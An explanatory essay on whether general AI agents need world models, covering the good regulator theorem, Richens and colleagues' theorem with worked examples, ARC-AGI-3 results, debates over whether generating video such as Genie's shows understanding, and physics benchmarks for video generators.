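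Let $S$ be the state of the system (say, the temperature outdoors), $R$ the regulator's response (the heater setting) and $Z$ the outcome (the temperature indoors). Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy $H(Z)$, which is low when the outcome is predictable. According to a table in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the core of their result is that the simplest regulators that minimise $H(Z)$ follow a fixed rule $R = h(S)$, with one response for each state.

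Suppose that on cold mornings a thermostat sometimes uses setting 6 and sometimes setting 8. If the two settings lead to different room temperatures, always using the same one would make the temperature more predictable. If they lead to the same temperature, switching between them achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would use only one.

The theorem proves much less than its title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in the title is wrong. The "model" is also just the rule $h$, which specifies what to do in each state and does not predict what will happen next. The rule can even give the same response in every state. In a deep cellar that stays cool in all weathers, for example, the best regulator always leaves the heater off, and the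 theorem counts that fixed response as a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. According to *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, the mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper and had to guess at its central result.

In a repaired version of the theorem, Virgo and colleagues prove that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses things. This holds for a very wide class of agents, but the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The result is therefore compatible with the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model.

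### What Richens and colleagues proved

A thermostat can follow a fixed rule because it has only one task. Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must know to do many tasks, including ones with several steps, in *General agents contain world models* (2025, also circulated as *General Agents Need World Models*). The paper challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and an intelligent agent can simply react to it.

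The environment in the paper has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is an approximate table of these probabilities, which would be enough to simulate the environment step by step. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the complete state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

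The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault, so it has to judge which is more likely to work.

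The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$, meaning that for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

where the maximum is the success rate of the best possible policy $\pi$. The theorem is that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

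$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### A worked example

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. To infer this figure from a robot's behaviour, a researcher gives the robot a choice between two goals. One is to press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times. The other is to press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times. The buttons only show which bet the robot has taken.

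The chances of success follow from the binomial distribution:

| $k$ | Blue: opens at most $k$ times | Red: opens more than $k$ times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | blue |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | blue |

As the researcher raises $k$, a perfect agent switches from red to blue at $k = 3$. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 30%. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any true probability between about 26% and 35% would have produced the same switch.

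The estimate is less precise for a worse agent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the robot may take the inferior bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore press either button at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, but not at 1 or 4. The switch can come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 20% and 40%.

Ten pushes count as a goal of depth 21, because each push involves two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then the result) and the button adds one more. For the same door, the theorem guarantees these maximum errors:

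| Goal depth | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 pushes) | 14.5 points | 20.5 points | 45.8 points |
| 201 (100 pushes) | 4.6 points | 6.5 points | 14.5 points |
| 2,001 (1,000 pushes) | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |

The upper limit on the error falls with the square root of the depth, so goals a hundred times as deep give ten times the precision. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 reveals as much about the door as a perfect agent does at depth 21.

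The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a push has one chance in a thousand of breaking the hinge, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.3 percentage points even for a perfect agent, which is three times the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore treat the accident as impossible.

Agents with only one-step goals are an exception, because the need for a model comes from planning over several steps. A robot that only ever needs to open a door with its next action has to know whether pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works. It would push whether the success rates were 30% and 20% or 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

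### How far the theorem reaches

Requiring an agent to be competent at every goal up to a certain depth is unrealistic, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens without that requirement. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

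*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the earlier result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state can't keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. Its model may then be accurate only for certain transitions. An online shopping agent, for example, may know exactly what the login button does but be quite wrong about pages it never uses.

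One could object that the proof assumes its conclusion. Giving an agent a goal such as "make the door open at most three times in ten" is close to asking it for the probability that the door opens, since it must know that probability to choose well. Ordinary tasks rarely depend on such counts. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too, but they have not shown that everyday tasks form such a set. They also caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

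### The gap between the theorem and Genie

This theorem is about what a capable agent already contains. It doesn't imply that anyone must build a separate world model, or specify where the agent should train. An agent could acquire its model from text, recordings, a physical robot's mistakes or a programmed game, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI needs something like Genie, although both come from Google DeepMind.

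The states in the theorem can be as abstract as "door open" and "door shut", so the model inside the agent need not predict pixels and may resemble Kelvin's pulleys more than Genie's video. A robot pouring a drink has to predict the level of the liquid, but to generate video of the same scene, Genie must also produce the reflections in the glass and the pattern on the tablecloth. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. It also notes that researchers use "world model" for both video generators and the model implicit in an agent's policy, which makes the two easy to confuse.

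The theorem does give some support to explicit world models. If an agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers may do better to train it directly. Richens and colleagues present this as a reason to favour designs with a built-in model, such as those Yann LeCun advocates. Because the argument is about efficiency, it favours Genie's approach only if generating video is an efficient way to learn what agents need.

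### Agents that built their own models

The best evidence that general intelligence doesn't need generated worlds is what language models achieved in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, lists the proof among the breakthroughs of current models.

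A Lean proof is an environment. The state is the list of statements still to prove, an action is a proof step, and Lean's response determines the next state. An agent that can plan long proofs presumably has some model of what different steps will do. However, it can also try a step and easily undo it if it fails, whereas a robot that drops and breaks a glass cannot.

ARC-AGI-3 is a closer test of the argument because it puts agents in unfamiliar worlds. Its games are turn-based and played on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and aim by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists forming a model among the abilities the test measures. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

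AI systems improved quickly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18% in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

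These agents did use world models, though very different ones from Genie. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own and planned moves from them. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze with guards and moving patrols. These handled navigation, combat and the patrols' movements, and another compared its predictions with what happened. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a similar agent that kept a running memory and used executable code as its simulator. With this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85.1% on the 25 public games, against 13.3% without the extra software, although the two runs had different budgets.

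This is roughly what one would expect from Richens and colleagues' work. To succeed at many multi-step goals, the agent formed a predictive model while playing. It did this in symbols, without generating any video.

It is harder to establish whether these systems trained in generated worlds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions only pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't list the data or environments. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that little is known about how the system works. The dates suggest that the systems didn't train in Genie 4. ARC Prize published its GPT-6 Astra results on 3 September, almost eight weeks before Google announced Genie 4, and developers got access to Genie 4 only the day before Alpöge released the proof. Google's rivals are also unlikely to have trained large models through the subscriber app for Genie 3, because its sessions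 are short. But OpenAI or Anthropic could have used generated worlds of their own, and their models learned from images as well as text. There is therefore very strong evidence that such feats don't require Genie, but weaker evidence that they don't require any generated worlds.

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated by GPT-6 Astra's notes but considers their robustness the key unanswered question. The agents' models may also be less orderly outside such games. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that current language-model agents have only fragments of a world model, scattered among prompts, network weights, tools and stored notes, which makes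 them hard to inspect or update.

### What still goes wrong with images and space

Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy but at least one AI model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave the questions to 18 models. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

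More reasoning helped surprisingly little with images. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3.1 points on vision. A model that misreads a picture presumably can't recover by reasoning longer from the wrong facts. People, unlike the model, did better on vision than on mathematics and logic.

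However, the 73% figure relies on another AI model's classification of the errors, although a second model produced almost the same share. About 58% of the questions included an image, and weaker models gave most of the wrong answers. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, compared with 90.8% for individual people on the original version of each question.

More importantly, perceiving a scene is different from predicting how it will change. Most of the visual questions are about what is in a still image. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for basic physics, gravity and object permanence. Better perception might fix many of the errors without any world model. Training on generated video could conceivably improve perception too, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test that.

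Two other recent tests had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions on skills from reading text to tracking objects, and found that models are consistently weak at tasks that are easy for people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The remaining 41% or so came from failing to infer what the image doesn't show, such as an earlier event, the number of objects behind an obstacle or somebody's motive. These errors are the most relevant here because a good model of the world would help with working out what is hidden or what happened earlier.

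Current results on robots point the other way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Robotics, a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. The test is a trial version, and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks. General-purpose language models can evidently do much of what a robot needs, but choosing the next step in a task is a different skill from controlling a hand as it grips a wet plate, and a model that scores well on the first may not be good at the second.

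### How much depends on physical skill

If AGI covers only non-physical tasks, as in Google DeepMind's own *Levels of AGI*, the case that it needs a model like Genie is very weak. A general agent would need predictive models of proofs, programs, markets and people, and language models have started to build them for at least proofs and programs without generating images. The agent would still need some physical knowledge, for example to advise someone on getting a piano down a staircase, but probably not enough to generate a picture of the scene.

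The answer changes if AGI must also perform physical tasks. ARC Prize's definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, would include riding a bicycle and folding a shirt. Such tasks involve long chains of actions with uncertain results, so the theorem implies that an agent that reliably completes them must contain fairly accurate estimates of how likely a wheel is to slip or a sleeve to catch. A predictive model of the physical world is then nearly necessary. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it.

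The agent still has to learn that model somewhere, and generated worlds are one of several possible sources. They carry a risk because, by the same theorem, an agent must learn the probabilities of the environment where it succeeds. Suppose a dropped glass breaks 60% of the time in Genie's worlds and 90% of the time on a real tiled floor. An agent that trained only in Genie and became good at long tasks involving glasses there would have learned the 60% figure. More practice in Genie would bring its estimate closer to 60% without correcting it for the real floor.

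## Whether producing a convincing world shows understanding of the real one

If dropped glasses in a generated kitchen break 60% of the time instead of 90%, the physics is inaccurate, but every clip looks plausible because real glasses do sometimes survive. A viewer would have to watch a dozen or more drops and know the real breakage rate to suspect anything.

Someone who understands why a glass breaks when dropped can usually say what would happen if it landed on carpet or were made of plastic, and why. But people use the word "understanding" for several different abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Whether the TechRadar columnist is right that convincing fake worlds don't show understanding of the real one depends on which ability is meant.

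### What counts as understanding

Philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the debate over whether language models understand what they write. It cites a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, in which about 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

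On the simplest, behavioural account, a system understands a subject if it answers questions about it correctly, including in new cases. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes roughly this kind of framework, in which the questions, answers and explanations can vary with the purpose. Anyone can test a system this way, but a system can also answer correctly by relying on patterns that happen to accompany the right answers. This is called shortcut learning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, a language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote and asked which of two statements was consistent with that. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answers, and when they removed this clue, BERT did little better than chance. A video model could learn shortcuts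 too. It might learn that cups near the edge of a table nearly always fall, if people seldom post videos of the ones that don't.

Mitchell and Krakauer themselves lean towards a different account, in which human understanding consists of "highly compressed, causally based models of the world". They illustrate it with astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Ptolemy's predictions were useful for centuries, so prediction alone doesn't explain why Newton's theory seems to give more understanding. Newton's theory is much more compact and also covers cases nobody has observed, such as a planet circling a star twice as heavy as the Sun.

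On the strictest account, understanding requires an explanation. Michael Strevens defends this view in *No Understanding Without Explanation*, while Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* defends the view that understanding is a form of compression. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), a paper on the logic of understanding, cites both.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter to show what explanation adds to tracking events. Spring-loaded dominoes, which stand up again after falling, form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. One chain of dominoes falls if the computer finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none. Someone puts 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. A person who tracks every domino can say only that a particular domino in the "divisor" chain never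 fell because its neighbour never fell, nor did the one before that, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi leave video generators out of their argument, but it applies to them too. A generator could produce flawless footage of this machine with nothing in it that corresponds to primality. Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a world model could simply include "641 is prime" among its states, and object that additions like this could be used to explain away any failure of the theory. That objection seems too quick, because the addition makes a testable difference. A system that has the concept of primality can work out by arithmetic, without simulating any falls, that 643 dominoes will set off the same chain as 641 and that 645 will not.

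Explanations can also mislead. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can correctly answer the key questions about a concept without understanding it. Genie produces pictures and sound, so any explanation would probably come from Gemini and be evidence about Gemini's understanding rather than Genie's.

### From creating to understanding

Demis Hassabis has stated most clearly Google's argument that generating a convincing world shows understanding of the real one. In a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry for Google DeepMind's podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis* (2025), he says that words capture a lot about the world but leave out much of its spatial and mechanical side. He then proposes generating realistic worlds as a test of whether a system has grasped that side: "if you can generate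 it, then in a sense, you must have understood". He immediately rephrases this more modestly, saying that the system must have encapsulated a lot of the mechanics of the world.

Hassabis had used the argument before. At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he said of Genie 3 and Veo that generating something is "an expression of your system understanding those dynamics" (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He gave his most careful version in July 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), when he called coherent prediction of the next frames "a form of understanding" but said Veo 3 lacks a deep philosophical understanding. He compared its grasp of physics to a child's intuitions rather than a PhD student's ability to unpack the equations.

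So Hassabis is claiming either that these models behave correctly or that they have learned a rough causal model, not that they can explain anything. When Fry asked about physics that looks plausible but is wrong, he conceded that the models' physics was approximate. It looked realistic at a casual glance but was not yet accurate enough to rely on for robotics. His team was building a benchmark from game-engine simulations of balls on tracks and swinging pendulums to test whether the models had captured Newton's laws. Popular AI points out that Genie 4 launched without a reproducible physics benchmark.

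The argument resembles a famous line by the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which was on his blackboard at Caltech when he died in 1988. Let $C$ stand for "can create it" and $U$ for "understands it". Feynman's line and its logical equivalent are

$$\neg C \Rightarrow \neg U \qquad \text{or} \qquad U \Rightarrow C$$

Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" makes creation necessary for understanding, but the argument that Genie 4 understands the world because it can create a convincing one needs creation to be sufficient. Lifeguards must be able to swim, for example, but not everyone who can swim is a lifeguard. Feynman probably also meant something more demanding by "create". The same blackboard had a reminder to know how to solve every problem that has been solved, which suggests he meant working out a result from scratch. Generating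 a waterfall after training on a great many videos of waterfalls doesn't require that.

Hassabis can accept all this and still treat generation as evidence of understanding, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how easily a model can generate a convincing world without understanding the real one.

### Cases where they come apart

A game engine that computes collisions from Newton's laws probably simulates crates and billiard balls more accurately than Genie does, but hardly anyone would say that the engine understands collisions, presumably because the understanding is the programmers'. Hassabis contrasts such engines with Genie 3, which he says "reverse engineered" its physics from video. But he adds that its training data included some synthetic material from game engines, so part of its physics may also have come from programmers.

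But the source of the rules can't be the whole difference, since physics students also get Newton's laws from someone else. A student can apply those laws to situations the teacher never set up, such as judging whether a shelf will hold or noticing that a film stunt is impossible, while the engine can only run its program. This counts against the view that a compact causal model is enough for understanding, because the engine has one.

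In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case, an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply. It would pass any test of conversation within that limit, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A visual version that stored a suitable clip for every series of button presses would meet the behavioural standard perfectly without having a causal model.

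Nobody could build the machine. With eight buttons and 24 frames a second, one minute of play allows $8^{1440}$, or about $10^{1300}$, different series of presses, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block was arguing in principle that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. In practice, the fact that nobody could build the machine helps Google's case, because any real system that copes with a wide range of new inputs must be doing something other than looking them up.

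People can also understand things they can't depict. A physicist who can't draw may understand a breaking wave thoroughly. This example refutes Feynman's line if "create" means making images, but not if it includes writing the equations or building a wave tank.

A person who catches a ball without knowing any laws of motion is harder to classify. Suppose the catcher is standing where the ball will land after a flight of $T$ seconds. Ignoring air resistance, at time $t$ the ball's height is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$ and its horizontal distance from the catcher is $v(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $v$ is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent of the angle at which the catcher looks up is then

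$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

which rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball is going overhead and the catcher should back up. If it slows down, the catcher should run in. This method needs no value for $g$ or $v$ and would work on the Moon.

The catcher plausibly has the childlike grasp of physics that Hassabis had in mind. But the method also shows that a successful action may need little knowledge, since the catcher can keep watching the real ball. Genie can't use this method because it has to generate the ball. It needs to work out the ball's flight, or at least imitate flights from its training videos.

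| Case | Generates a convincing world | Right results in new cases | Compact causal model | Can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | yes | yes, within its coded rules | yes, from its programmers | no |
| Block's machine, visual version | yes | yes, up to its time limit | no | no |
| Physicist who can't draw | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Person catching a ball | no | yes, at catching | not necessarily | no |

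### The Generative AI Paradox and later studies

In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to measure the gap between creating and understanding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. In symbols, if a person and a model generate equally well on a task $t$, the person should understand more by a clear margin $\epsilon$:

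$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \ \Rightarrow\ u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, the model had to pick the right answer from a list, for a task it could also do by writing an answer. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about something a model had just generated. GPT-4, for instance, wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

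On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at generating answers but did worse than people at choosing the right one. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the datasets. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, its accuracy fell from 100% when the alternatives were obviously wrong to 19% when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases.

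The evidence on images is weaker. Midjourney generated the pictures and other models, such as CLIP and BLIP-2, interpreted them, so the study didn't test whether any system understood the pictures it had made. West and colleagues also assumed, reasonably, that an average person would draw worse than Midjourney but could answer questions about their own drawings almost perfectly.

These error rates do not apply to current models, the best of which made few mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' questions. The 2023 study still shows that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other.

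Later researchers have looked for the gap in unified models, which both interpret and generate images. *GIR-Bench* (2025) found the opposite gap, in which models often had the knowledge a picture required but failed to use it when generating. It attributes this partly to a narrow connection between a capable language model and a separate image generator. Genie 4 may have a similar weakness, at least in the robotics demonstration, where Gemini passes its plan to Genie as text captions. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) tests the link between understanding and generation with synthetic data, to separate failures of knowledge from failures of reasoning. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 unified models with the models they were built on, and found that generation could help or harm understanding.

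None of these studies tested an interactive world model, but they make it risky to infer how much a system understands from how well it generates, or the reverse.

### Google's best reply

Google could answer that Genie isn't like any of the awkward cases, because as far as anyone knows it has no hand-written laws of motion, and it can't be a giant look-up table. If it predicts well in an unlimited range of new scenes, whatever the user does in them, the best explanation is that it has learned something about what causes what.

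The figures for the first Genie show why this argument is persuasive. Its training clips contained about 1.1 billion frames. With eight buttons and ten frames a second, one second of play from one starting picture allows $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, sequences of button presses. Many of these would look nearly the same, but the model could not have stored a separate outcome for each sequence in every scene.

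This is a better argument against look-up tables than against shortcuts. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) describes a choice between world models that discover the laws of physics and "sophisticated pixel predictors". There may be many possibilities between those extremes, as Brodjian, Hobley and Perona found with small models of about 25 million parameters in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026). They trained some of these models on moves from the board game Othello and others on Rayworld, a simple world where two discs drift at constant speed and the model receives only a one-dimensional view of them.

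The researchers could read the true state of either world from a model's internal activity. They then tried to edit that state, for example by changing the activity as if a disc had moved, and checked whether the next frame showed the disc in its new place. Editing along the directions their decoder had found worked in standard Othello but failed for the discs' continuous positions in Rayworld. The Rayworld model apparently shifted its recent frames along and then refined the result, without forming a single abstract record of where the discs were. So a model can predict well without working like a simulator internally.

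However, Rayworld's discs never collide, so there was very little cause and effect to learn. Simplifying the rules of Othello also made the game's state harder to edit in the model, which suggests that models form a simulator-like state when prediction requires one. Predicting real scenes, which are full of collisions and hidden objects, may depend more on such a state. Brodjian and colleagues also controlled the Rayworld model by training a separate map from disc positions to internal activity.

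Researchers can't yet do the same for Genie 4 because Google hasn't released its internals. Even with access, it might be difficult. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) avoided diffusion-based generators because they spread their computation over many denoising steps, and at least one earlier version of Genie, Genie 2, was diffusion-based. For now, the reply has to rest on Genie's behaviour.

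### Accuracy under intervention

The behaviour that matters most is what happens when somebody interferes. Suppose that it rains 20% of the time, and that people in the street have umbrellas up 90% of the time when it is raining and 5% of the time when it is dry. Then

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{umbrellas}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 82\%, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{umbrellas})) = 20\%$$

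The $do$ means that someone has made everyone open an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. A generator that had learned only which things appear together would tend to make it rain whenever a user typed "everyone opens an umbrella", and the footage would look natural.

Hassabis told Fridman that he would once have expected a system to need to act in the world to grasp intuitive physics, and was surprised by how much it could learn from passive observation. But a model trained on passive video can most easily confuse what follows an action with what the action causes. Recordings that include players' actions help only partly, because players have reasons for what they do. If they tend to jump when they remember a pit just beyond the edge of the screen, a model could learn that jumping makes pits appear.

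Typed changes alone aren't enough to test understanding. In their conference abstract on Genie 3, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer of Google DeepMind say that promptable events let users "model counterfactuals". Modeling a true counterfactual means changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and following the consequences. If a user adds a storm and the generator also rearranges the street, nobody can tell which differences the storm caused.

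Google's reply therefore needs Genie 4 to be accurate when people intervene, including in ways that are rare in its training videos. A fair test would have to measure:

- how closely its results match real measurements or an exact simulation. Impressions won't do, and *WorldReasonBench* (2026) notes that AI judges that score a video in a single pass are too generous to anything that looks plausible;
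- how often each outcome occurs. Two hundred drops of the same glass would estimate its breakage rate to within about seven percentage points, enough to tell 60% from 90%;
- whether changing one cause, such as the height of the drop or the hardness of the floor, changes the result by the right amount and leaves unrelated things alone;
- whether different actions under the same caption lead to different results, and how well Genie performs without Gemini's planning;
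- whether its accuracy holds for speeds, materials and combinations of objects that people seldom film;
- whether an object left behind a wall is still the same object in the same place when the user comes back, one of the checks that Popular AI proposes;
- how often it fails over all runs, including the ones that would never make it into a launch video.

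## What tests of physics and persistence have found

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of Genie 4 that meets those conditions. Researchers have run parts of such a test on small video models, commercial video generators and Genie 3.

### Rolling balls

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports the cleanest experiment, in which video models were trained from scratch on a simulated two-dimensional world where coloured balls roll, collide or fall. The simulator follows Newton's laws, and the researchers chose every training video, so they knew how the balls should move and exactly what each model had seen. A model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then measured the speed of the generated ball.

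In the easiest task, a ball rolls at constant speed, so the model only has to keep the speed the same. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. The measuring program had an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 with 30,000 videos to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

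Kang and colleagues call the mistakes "case-based", meaning that the model imitates the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two groups. Another model, trained on fast balls rolling in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball rolling to the right turn round. A third, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. In all 1,400 test cases of this kind, the shape changed to match the colour.

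The same study also found that more, and more varied, training data made the videos more plausible, which is encouraging for Google. In a harder task, each scene combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and standing sticks. When a model had trained on only six of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. This fell to 10% with 60 combinations and ten times as many videos in training. The models also handled speeds missing from the training data well when the data included speeds close to the gap on both sides.

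These were small models trained only on simple shapes, so their error rates are a poor guide to Genie's. The pattern of their errors is more informative. A model trained on an enormous range of video will rarely be tested on situations far from its training data, so its output may look right nearly all the time without the model having learned a general law. If so, its errors should be concentrated in unusual cases, which casual users seldom try.

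### Filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, a January 2025 study by Saman Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested commercial-scale generators against real events. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes, and in another, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. A model receives the beginning of the video, either a single frame or up to three seconds of footage, and generates the next five seconds.

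The main measure compares where things move. If $M_{\text{real}}$ is the set of pixels where something moves in the real video and $M_{\text{gen}}$ is the same for the generated one, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Even two takes of the same real experiment scored only 0.678, because dominoes and liquids never behave in quite the same way twice. The best model scored 0.204. The benchmark combines this with measures of when things move, how much they move and how the pixels differ, and sets the scale so that a second real take gets 100. The best of eight model versions, Google's VideoPoet, got 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora got 10.0.

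Motamed and colleagues measured realism separately by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real video and a generated one and asking which was generated. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini identified the videos from one version of Google's Lumiere 86.9% of the time, but Sora's only 55.6%. Sora was therefore the most convincing model, but it also had the lowest physics score. In the match experiment, each frame from another generator, Runway Gen 3, looked fine on its own, but a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

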